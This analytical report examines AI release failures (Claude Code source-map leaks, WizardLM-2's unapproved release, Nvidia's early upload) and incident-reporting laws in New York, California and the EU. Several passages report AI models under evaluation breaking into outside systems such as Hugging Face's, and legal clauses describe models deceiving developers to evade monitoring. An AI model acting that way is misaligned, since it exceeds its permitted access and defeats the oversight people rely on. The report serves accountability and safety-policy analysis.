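Cherny explained more fully on X that the team's release process had a few manual steps and that the team had done one of them incorrectly. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* quotes him as writing that such an error is "never an individual's fault" and that the cause lies in the process, the culture or the infrastructure. The Times of India's *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of $2.5 billion coding tool, makes a ‘clarification’* reports that when somebody asked whether the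 person responsible was still breathing, Cherny answered that he had full trust in them and that anyone could have made the same mistake. It also reports that Anthropic fired nobody and that the fix would be more automation, with Claude checking the results before a release.

The company's statement attributed the event to "human error", which suggests that the person should have been more careful. Cherny's posts imply that even careful people will eventually get a manual step wrong, so the team should remove the step. His explanation is more useful, and he wasn't shifting blame elsewhere, since he leads the team whose process he was criticizing.

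Paz, who had helped find the exposed drafts, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He also said that large companies usually require several checks before code goes out, and that Anthropic apparently had no such process. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards.

In Reason's terms, a shortcut would be a violation, while a step done wrongly is a slip or lapse. A company can respond to a slip by automating the step, but if engineers are taking shortcuts, it has to ask why they feel pressed to. Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out a shortcut but strengthens Paz's other charge. If staff used all the normal safeguards and the source code still went out, those safeguards couldn't catch this error. Cherny's account supports the same conclusion, because a process in which one wrong step publishes everything has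 no working check after that step.

### Takedowns that removed too much

Anthropic tried to get the copies removed from GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under this US law, a company that hosts other people's files can avoid liability for copyright infringement if it removes material when the owner sends a valid notice. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* normally requires the owner to list every fork that infringes, because forks belong to different users who may have changed them. But if a network has more than 100 linked repositories, GitHub may disable all of it if the owner swears, based on a representative sample, that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the original.

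Anthropic's takedown notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. GitHub explained in a note attached to the notice, which Ars Technica quoted, that the sender had claimed all or most of the forks were infringing.

Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds examples and documentation. PiunikaWeb reported that the fork of one developer, known as Theo, contained no leaked code, only his edit to an instruction file. The leaked copy probably belonged to the same network of forks as Anthropic's public repository, so an order against the network affected both.

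Anthropic acknowledged that the takedown had affected more repositories than it intended, Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reported. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reported that Cherny said this was not intentional and that another Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, called it a communication mistake. The company then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Those 97 repositories are 1.2% of the number GitHub had disabled.

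Anthropic had made the same sworn claim in March 2025, in a notice to GitHub against a project called OpenAGI, whose developer had extracted the code from the official Claude Code package and removed the login requirement. Anthropic (2025) swore that all or most of the forks infringed, using the wording that GitHub's policy supplies. The claim made little difference then, because the network had only 15 repositories and Anthropic had listed all the forks it knew of. Someone may have reused the text in the 2026 notice, where the claim led GitHub to disable thousands of repositories. If so, the reused sentence would be a latent condition too, in a legal form instead of a software setting.

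GitHub could restore the wrongly disabled repositories, but Anthropic could not recall its code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* noted that one programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available despite the takedowns. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so a takedown notice has less force against a thorough rewrite, though a close translation may still infringe.

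### Two leaks of Claude Code or three?

Anthropic had already published the source of Claude Code by accident in February 2025, when the product was new, also through a source map in the npm package. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic coding tool exposes full source code again after packaging error* reports that Anthropic removed the release and deleted the map. CodePawl adds that somebody later recovered the code from a text editor's undo history. GitHub's public record of takedown notices includes one from Anthropic against the repository dnakov/claude-code, which Anthropic said contained its original work.

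Several accounts call the March 2026 leak the third of its kind. InfoQ wrote that it was "reportedly" the third, without listing the others. CodePawl dated the three leaks to February 2025, about September 2025 and March 2026, but gave no evidence for the September leak. Axios and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* counted only two.

The higher number may only reflect a different way of counting. Noqta (2026) named two versions from 2025 that contained source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, but still called the 2026 leak the second. Someone who counted the two early versions separately, rather than as one episode, would reach three. Noqta gave no source for the version numbers either. Two leaks are well established, but the third will remain unproven unless someone produces a package or a report from September 2025.

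### What the repeat shows

| | February 2025 | March 26, 2026 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became public | Source code of an early Claude Code | Nearly 3,000 website files, including drafts | About 512,000 lines of Claude Code |
| Immediate cause | A source map in the package | Files left on the public default | A source map in the package |
| What Anthropic withdrew | The release and its map | Public access to the store | Version 2.1.88 |
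| Lasting repair it described | None known | None known | More automation, with checks by Claude |
| Source | Tech Newsday | Nolan | InfoQ; ITPro; The Times of India |

A company that blames its process for a mistake, rather than a person, is supposed to fix the process, and a repeat of the mistake is reason to doubt that it did. If Anthropic had learned from the February 2025 leak, a source map should have been much less likely to reach the public again.

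Some invented numbers show how much the repeat should count against the company. Suppose the team made 200 releases between the two leaks, and that it handled the source map correctly 99% of the time. Without any further barrier, the chance of at least one more leak was

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If Anthropic had added a check that caught nine out of ten such errors, the chance of a repeat would have been 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A repeat is nearly five times as likely without the check as with it. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should now be about 83% confident that there was no effective check.

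Anthropic could have ended up without an effective check in several ways. It may have deleted the exposed files in 2025 and changed nothing else. It may have added a manual step, which worked until somebody got it wrong, and Cherny's account fits this well. Or it may have had a good automatic check and lost it when the team changed its build tools. The last case would be the most forgivable, but the lesson from 2025 would still have been lost, because a fix can disappear unnoticed if nobody tests it after a change.

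A postmortem could settle which of these happened. In April 2026 InfoQ wrote that Anthropic had not publicly described any specific repair beyond withdrawing the affected versions. By then Cherny had mentioned "a few improvements to the automation" and said a couple more were coming. In his posts he gave a type of cause and a general direction for the repair, but he didn't identify the failed step, explain why the earlier repair failed, or list corrective actions an outsider could check. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a full postmortem, though it may have written one for its own staff.

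The exposed drafts are weaker evidence about learning, because nobody had reported an earlier leak from the website's storage. But as with the leaked code, keeping the files private depended on a person remembering a step every time. Files in the website's store were public unless somebody changed a setting. Under InfoQ's explanation of the code leak, the map was generated unless somebody turned that off, and it went into the package unless somebody excluded it.

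But a similar weakness doesn't prove a shared cause, because two teams at one company could make the same mistake independently. An outside supplier made the content management system, while Anthropic's engineers ran the release process for Claude Code, and different people probably used each. Unsafe defaults are also common in the industry. Nolan recalled that in late 2025 Apple published its redesigned App Store website with debugging files that let anyone read the site's code.

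The stronger reason to suspect a shared cause is how Anthropic learned of the exposures. A journalist told it about the drafts, and a stranger on X announced the source map. A company that regularly searched its own public storage and packages, as an outsider would, might have found both first. The same search would cover both systems, so its absence or failure is plausibly a shared cause of the two leaks. Improving the release process for Claude Code wouldn't fix that problem. If the process explanation is right, Anthropic should have looked for unsafe defaults across the company after the second exposure in a week, but there is no public sign that it did.

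### Going faster and adding a check

Many people would respond to an accidental release by slowing down and having a second person approve each release. Cherny wanted to speed the process up through automation. A script can check each release without making it wait for a human reviewer. It can list the package's contents and stop the release if it finds a source map, which takes a few seconds and avoids errors caused by fatigue.

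The same invented figures show how speed and checking interact. The team makes an error in 1% of releases, and an automatic check catches 99% of those errors.

| Number of releases | Automatic check | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 87% |
| 200 | Yes | 2% |
| 1,600 | No | Almost 100% |
| 1,600 | Yes | 15% |

A team that releases eight times as often with the check is much safer than the slower team without it, but less safe than a slow team with it. To get back to 2%, the faster team would need a check that misses only one error in 800. Automation can therefore justify some extra speed, but a company that keeps speeding up has to keep improving its checks.

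*Claude Code is writing all the code* (Fortune, 2026), a summary of a talk that Cherny gave in June, reports in its headline that Anthropic's output is eight times its former level. Once Claude wrote most of the code, reviewing it became the slowest step, a shift Cherny calls bottleneck migration, so Anthropic gave that job to a team of Claude instances too. One developer used Claude to rewrite Bun in another programming language in six days, a job that Cherny said would have taken a human team about a year. No human reviewer could read code that fast, so requiring a person to approve everything would give up most of the gain in speed.

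Cherny said that review by several Claude agents with different perspectives catches "pretty much every bug". This is the developer's description of its own product, without a published error rate, and it concerns bugs in code more than files that don't belong in a package. The agents may also miss the same problems, since they run on the same or similar models. If the model that prepares a release and the model that checks it overlook the same kind of file, the check adds very little.

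For a known danger such as a source map, a fixed rule is better than a model because it produces the same result every time and the team can test it by trying to publish a forbidden file. A model is more useful for dangers that nobody has written a rule for, such as a customer's name in a test file. Both checks are best run immediately before the upload to npm, when an engineer can still correct an error easily and before strangers can copy the files.

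Willison reported that by July, Anthropic's staff still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code themselves but relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This division makes sense if the company classifies changes by the damage they could do. The settings that decide what goes into a package are only a few lines long and don't affect how the product works, so staff could easily class them as an outer layer, even though, according to InfoQ, one wrong entry there is enough to publish everything.

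## Models published before required checks: WizardLM-2 and early uploads

The Microsoft researchers who released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 meant to publish every file, but the company had not approved the release. A script that looks for stray files would not have flagged this upload, though it would have caught the source map that Anthropic's staff published by accident.

### The release and the withdrawal

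The WizardLM team, part of Microsoft's research group in Beijing, announced a family of three models on Monday, April 15. The largest, with 141 billion parameters, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model that Mistral had released the week before. The team rated its largest model just behind a version of GPT-4 in its own comparison. The launch post linked to weights in Microsoft's official Hugging Face account.

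Microsoft withdrew the models within hours. The next day the team apologized in a post on X, which Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. The team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. It said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again as soon as possible. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

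A few hours was enough time for others to copy the model. The largest version is about 282 gigabytes and takes more than six hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection, so many hobbyists probably did not finish. A rented server with a one-gigabit connection can download it in about 38 minutes, and others need only one complete copy. Microsoft could not recall the model, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. In 2026 a copy on Hugging Face still had 9,808 downloads in one month.

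Microsoft also had a weaker legal position than Meta or Anthropic, which used copyright notices to slow the spread of their files. The WizardLM team had published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute it. Microsoft could have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant that license, but there is no sign that it did.

The withdrawal did more damage to people who had nothing to do with the new model. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* that Microsoft had also removed the team's older models, which broke some open-source projects. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said people had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month.

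### The approval that Microsoft required

A Microsoft employee told The Information that company policy required the Deployment Safety Board to approve any AI model before publication. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes the report, which adds that the board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

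Microsoft (2023) had described a narrower role in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It described the board as a joint body with OpenAI, with procedures dating from 2021, that reviewed models above certain capability thresholds. Teams documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. GPT-4 went through this review, and Microsoft then did its own second review of each product that used such a model.

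A fine-tuned Mixtral model is unlikely to have crossed a threshold meant for GPT-4. Microsoft may have extended the board's role by April 2024, which would fit the researchers' mention of a new process, or the employee may have used the board's name for a wider set of internal reviews. The researchers wrote on Hugging Face that all new models had to complete toxicity testing, so they accepted that the rule applied to them.

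The WizardLM-2 team's explanation leaves open what kind of error they made. In Reason's terms, it was a lapse if they knew about the test and forgot it, and a mistake if they followed the older process because nobody had taught them the new one. A reminder might prevent a lapse, but it would do little for a team that does not know where to look for it.

Another Microsoft team followed a much fuller process for Phi-3, a set of small open models also released in April 2024. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the developers tested and retrained the models over several rounds, reducing harmful output by 75% on average. Microsoft evidently knew how to check an open model before release, but it had no reliable way to make every team do so.

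Microsoft may also have bypassed the board in 2022, this time deliberately. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an investigation by The New Yorker found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Fortune (2023) had earlier reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before its public launch. If The New Yorker is right, this was a deliberate violation, unlike the WizardLM-2 release. Both models could be launched without the board's approval, though Microsoft could at least switch off GPT-4 because it hosted the model.

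### Is a checklist a barrier?

Companies publish on Hugging Face through shared accounts. A member with permission to add files can create a page and upload a model to it. The site checks that person's credential, but it cannot check whether the company's safety board has met. Microsoft has not described how it set up its account, but the upload cannot have required the board's approval.

Microsoft's release checklist provided some protection, because a team that opens a checklist will usually run the tests on it. Pilots use checklists because reading one through catches steps that a tired person would skip. But a checklist works only for people who know it exists, and it relies on the same people whose errors it should catch. The checklist offered no protection against the problem the WizardLM team described.

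A technical barrier could turn the same rule into a condition of the upload:

1. The company takes publishing rights away from individual researchers and gives them to a single release program.
2. Reviewers who approve a model record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The program computes the hashes of the files that a team submits, and uploads them only if they match the approved ones.

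A team that had never heard of the new process would then learn about it when the upload failed. The program would also catch a team that changed its model after the review.

| Safeguard | If the team does not know the rule | If the team forgets a step | If someone evades the rule on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written checklist | The model goes out | Reading the list may catch it | The model goes out |
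| Dashboard of completed tests | The model goes out, unless a manager already knows about the project | A manager may notice the gap | A manager may notice the gap |
| Release program that checks for approval | The upload fails | The upload fails | The company's account is safe, but a personal account still works |

The release program protects much better against errors than against violations, because a researcher with a copy of the weights could post them from a personal account. It also checks only that reviewers approved a model, and hurried reviewers can approve a bad one. Microsoft's teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI projects for expert advice in 2024, or about 25 a week. If every small research model had to wait in the same line, researchers would have a strong reason to try to bypass it. Automatic tests could clear most low-risk models quickly and leave the experts more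 time for the rest.

### What an outside test found

Within days, the testing company Vijil ran a version of the test that Microsoft had missed. OctoAI, which sold access to AI models and was already hosting WizardLM-2, had hired Vijil to compare that model with the Mixtral model it came from and with an older Mixtral model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions.

Vijil used 9,900 prompts. Some came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Vijil generated others with an AI model built to provoke bad answers, and its experts wrote the rest. It chose the most provocative prompts in each category and had a separate program judge whether the answers were toxic. The pass rates that OctoAI published correspond to these numbers of failures:

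| Type of prompt | Prompts | WizardLM-2 | Mixtral-8x22B (base model) | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 70 | 7 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 10 |
| Insult | 1,000 | 35 | 244 | 46 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 204 | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 202 | 32 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 7 | 63 | 5 |
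| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Total | 9,900 | 112 (1.1%) | 949 (9.6%) | 136 (1.4%) |

WizardLM-2 failed toxicity tests about an eighth as often as its base model, which anyone could already download. People who rushed to get the withdrawn model because they expected it to be toxic would have found the base model more toxic.

OctoAI's overall scores, out of 100, were 98.33 for WizardLM-2, 89.46 for the base model and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The first two are simple averages of the pass rates in the nine categories. By the same method the third should be 98.49, so the 92.93 looks like an error. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about as well as Mistral's own instruction-following model.

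OctoAI was earning money from the model and Vijil sells such tests, so both had a financial interest in the results. Microsoft's own test may also have used different prompts or a stricter pass mark. Still, the gap between WizardLM-2 and its base model is too large for these doubts to matter much. The release probably did not change how much toxic text people could produce.

### No official result, and some changes to the process

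Microsoft does not appear to have published its own toxicity result or released the model again, and there is no public postmortem. Wiggers still mentioned the promise of a quick return when writing about the team 13 months later, as the researchers were leaving for the Chinese company Tencent. Microsoft may have lost some of what it could have learned from them about the missed step, unless somebody had written it down.

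Microsoft did change its release process that year. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published a few weeks after the withdrawal, described how senior experts reviewed generative AI applications before launch. The following year's report covered models as well as applications. By then Microsoft had a single internal tool for its AI policy requirements. Since mid-September 2024, a dashboard had tracked which teams had started using the tool and completed the requirements. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2025–2026 describes a central pre-release process for verifying that teams have dealt with the risks.

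A central tool is a sensible response to a team that did not know the rules, and the dashboard would help managers find other such teams. But Microsoft has not publicly connected either to WizardLM-2, and it cited the European Union's AI Act as one reason for its new model policies. It would probably have made many of these changes even without the WizardLM-2 release. Microsoft was also connecting the tool to its model training systems to record details automatically. A similar connection to its publishing accounts would have done more to prevent another release like WizardLM-2, but Microsoft has not announced one.

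### The same omission with a dangerous model

Suppose that the team had missed the same step with a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives this as an example of a high-risk capability if it would meaningfully help attackers of low to medium skill cause severe disruption. As in 2024, somebody with a fast connection would have had a full copy in under an hour, Microsoft would have deleted the original some hours later, and thousands of people a month would have kept downloading the copies, with no later barrier to prevent misuse.

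Toxicity testing might not have prevented this even if the team had remembered it. A program that checks for insults and threats will pass a polite answer containing working attack code. The model would have needed a test of its capabilities, by the Deployment Safety Board or someone else.

In 2024 this was a remote possibility because the team had fine-tuned a public model, so most of the abilities that a test could have found were already available to everyone. WizardLM-2 was therefore a weak near miss in terms of how close the public came to harm. It is stronger evidence about the barrier than most of the other leaks, because with those we have to guess whether a weakness in one system extends to another. If The Information's source was right, the team skipped the same approval that Microsoft relied on for every model, including any dangerous ones.

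Microsoft's most capable models now have more protection. Under the framework, the company tests for early signs of dangerous abilities during and after the main stage of training, after fine-tuning, and again before release. If it finds a high-risk capability, it encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and leaves the release decision to senior executives. If a team forgot the last test, the model would still have gone through the three earlier ones, and if those had found a high-risk capability, the team might not have access to the weights.

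These restrictions depend on somebody having assessed the model, however. A fine-tuned model gets its own assessment only if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as the original training. When Microsoft does not know the original figure for another company's advanced model, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a team working on a model the size of WizardLM-2 would reach the threshold after about

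3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 141,000,000,000) ≈ 4 trillion tokens.

Even a large fine-tuning run of a billion tokens would use about one four-thousandth of that. A second WizardLM-2 would therefore fall under Microsoft's general rules for AI, as the first did. This is reasonable for a chatbot based on a public model, since a little extra training seldom adds much danger. It is less reassuring if a team fine-tunes a strong public model on examples of software attacks, because a small amount of well-chosen training could make that model much more dangerous. For such models, Microsoft still needs a release process that teams can't skip by accident.

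### Early uploads of open models

Nvidia had a milder accident in December 2025. According to Winkler, in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, an employee mistakenly uploaded a parent directory to Hugging Face shortly before the release of the language model Nemotron 3 Nano, and a reader noticed and told the Reddit community. A parent directory contains the folder someone is working on and everything stored beside it. Nvidia (2025) officially released the model on December 15 as part of a family of open models in three sizes.

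Uploading a model a few days before its planned release is a weaker near miss than WizardLM-2 if the developer has finished its checks. The developer has already accepted that criminals will be able to download the weights and that it can't recall them. The error gives criminals the model a few days sooner, which matters little if they can keep it for years. The developer mainly loses control of its announcement. But if it had planned to run a final safety test in those few days, the early upload would be the same failure as Microsoft's. Outsiders can seldom tell which of the two happened, because developers rarely publish the dates of their tests.

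The greater danger in uploading a parent directory comes from the neighboring folders, which might contain a model the company had decided to keep private or a credential that opens other systems. The realistic worse outcome therefore resembles Anthropic's packaging error more than a premature release. A release program that accepts only approved files would guard against both, since it would reject anything in the directory that no reviewer had seen.

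## What developers disclose and what the law makes them report

Most of what the public knows about these releases comes from journalists, from strangers who found the files, or from the leakers themselves. The developers usually added only a statement or a few posts, because nothing required them to say more. Since 2025, several governments have set rules on reporting AI incidents. Each sets a threshold for how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it to the authorities. New York's legislature first set its threshold low enough to cover some near misses, then raised it so that a leak of weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

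### Scoring the developers' own accounts

Another company that wants to avoid the same failure, or a regulator that wants to know whether it could happen again, needs six things from a public account:

1. A timeline, with the dates when the exposure began, when the developer noticed and when it ended.
2. The direct cause, meaning the act or fault that let the material out.
3. The latent conditions that allowed one error to do so much.
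4. The scope, meaning what got out and who could have used it.
5. Corrective actions, described specifically enough that an outsider could tell whether the company took them.
6. A later check that they worked, such as a test in which engineers try to publish a forbidden file.

The table gives two points for a full answer, one for a partial answer and zero for no answer. It counts only what the developer itself made public.

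| Episode | Timeline | Direct cause | Latent conditions | Scope | Corrective actions | Later check | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Miqu (Mistral) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft files (Anthropic) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
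| Claude Code, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Another rater could reasonably change several of these scores by a point, but the overall pattern would be the same. Six of the seven accounts give at least part of the direct cause, which takes only a sentence to state, and the accounts for LLaMA and Miqu attributed the leak to people outside the company. Only one account gives a timeline, and none reports a later check on whether the fixes worked. Such a check would be useful because Claude Code's source leaked a second time, despite whatever Anthropic repaired after the first leak.

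Mythos Preview scores highest because of Anthropic's August risk report. A low score means that other companies had little to learn from. The company itself may still have learned something, since it may have written a thorough postmortem for its own staff.

Developers can do much better, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 after their models entered outside organizations' systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a technical report in which OpenAI admitted missing early signals. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates, causes, repairs and plans for an outside review.

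### How New York raised its threshold

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. That version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

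The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to report every "safety incident". This meant either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own without a user's request, the loss of a model's weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or unauthorized use of a model. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

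This comes close to a legal definition of a near miss, because a safeguard has failed and the failure shows that serious harm has become more likely. It covered both accidental and unauthorized releases.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), replaces this with a "critical safety incident", which also comes in four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), "that results in death or bodily injury"
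- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

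| What happened | June 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes weights by accident | "inadvertent release" | Not named |
| Somebody takes or copies weights | "theft, misappropriation", "unauthorized access" | "unauthorized access", "exfiltration" |
| Somebody misuses hosted access | "unauthorized use" | Not named |
| A safeguard fails | "critical failure" of controls | Not named |
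| What else must be true of a leak | It shows an increased risk of critical harm | Somebody dies or is injured |

The change in the last row matters most, but the missing words matter too. Suppose a member of the group that got into Mythos Preview had used it to attack a hospital, and one patient had died. The attacker would have used the model without touching its weights, so on an ordinary reading the weights clause would not have applied. One death is too few for the catastrophic-risk clause, and nobody would have lost control of the model, because it would have done what its user asked. Anthropic would therefore not have had to report the death, whereas under the June 2025 text the attack could have counted as unauthorized use.

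The four clauses can also exclude large financial losses. If criminals used stolen weights to defraud people of $900 million and injured nobody, none of the clauses would apply. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage under a separate section of the amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

Only the clause on deception still covers events that have not caused harm. New York will therefore require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk, but not when an employee publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model and nobody has yet been hurt.

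### When the clock starts

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A leak of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused an injury, so the 24-hour deadline does not cover a dangerous leak that has not yet hurt anyone. It can only speed up the report of a leak that has already injured someone and may soon kill or seriously injure others.

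The 72-hour deadline has the same problem. If a model's weights leaked in January and a criminal used them to injure someone in September, the developer would not have to file its first report until September. By then, anyone who wanted a copy could have made one. The developer might never have to report at all, because criminals have no reason to reveal which model they used. Hochul acknowledged part of this difficulty in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. She accepted that a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated party had modified might have limited knowledge of the incident.

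The lower threshold may have been law for eight days. The June 2025 text was due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026) gives the effective date as March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the replacement eight days later. Anthropic closed its exposed store of draft files on March 26, within that period. The store contained no weights, so the overlap probably had no legal consequences.

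Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. She was right that some of the wording was vague. Software agents constantly do things no user has specifically requested, and lawyers could argue about when a control failure is "critical". But "inadvertent release" of weights is fairly specific, and lawmakers could have kept it while removing the vaguer categories.

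### California's law and its first test

The amended New York list follows the four-part definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Mayer Brown (2025) explains that developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, five times as long as in New York, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

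California's reporting threshold also rose while the bill was before the legislature. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. The bill is also "very light-touch", according to the same analysis, and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, and that the state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

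OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The word "could" would bring some near misses back into scope. But the proposal concerns what models do, and people caused every leak from LLaMA to Mythos Preview, so OpenAI would still not have to report a tester who shared a credential.

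Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The future of all three state laws is uncertain, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. New York and California let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has recognized it as at least substantially equivalent. The California provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not require the federal standard to include any report to California.

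### The European Union's five-day rule

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

The code gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It expressly counts the exfiltration of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, whether a person or the model itself copies them out. Unlike the American laws, the code does not make reporting conditional on somebody being injured.

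The theft of a model's weights probably counts as a serious incident under the AI Act even if it has no known victims. A company could argue otherwise, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to some kind of serious harm. But the code gives exfiltration its own deadline, which would hardly be necessary if exfiltration counted only when it led to death or another listed harm. The weights of a leading model are also extremely valuable, so their theft could itself be serious harm to property.

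Under the code, a company that reports a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. A near miss alone doesn't require a report.

The code also calls for a much fuller report, covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root causes. A complete report would earn most of the 12 points in the table above. New York's form will require the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so a developer could fully comply and score two or three points. New York may require more later, since its new AI office can consider additional rules on "post-critical safety incident information", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). California's law gives the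 agency in charge no comparable general power to make rules.

### Which leaks would have been reportable?

None of these rules would have applied to LLaMA, because the model was too small. New York and California cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, and at roughly six operations per parameter for each token this comes to

6 × 65,000,000,000 × 1,400,000,000,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations,

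about 180 times too few. WizardLM-2 would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to qualify, far more than anyone was using in 2024. The comparison below therefore assumes that each law covered the developer and the model, and asks only whether the event would have crossed the threshold.

| Episode | New York, June 2025 text | New York as amended, and California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Probably not | No | Probably |
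| WizardLM-2 | Probably not | No | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | No | No | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably | No | Arguable |

The middle column is the easiest to fill in because none of the four episodes is known to have led to a death or injury, and none involved a model deceiving its developer. SB 53 was already in force when Claude Code's source leaked and when people gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, so for those two episodes the column also shows the actual outcome under the law.

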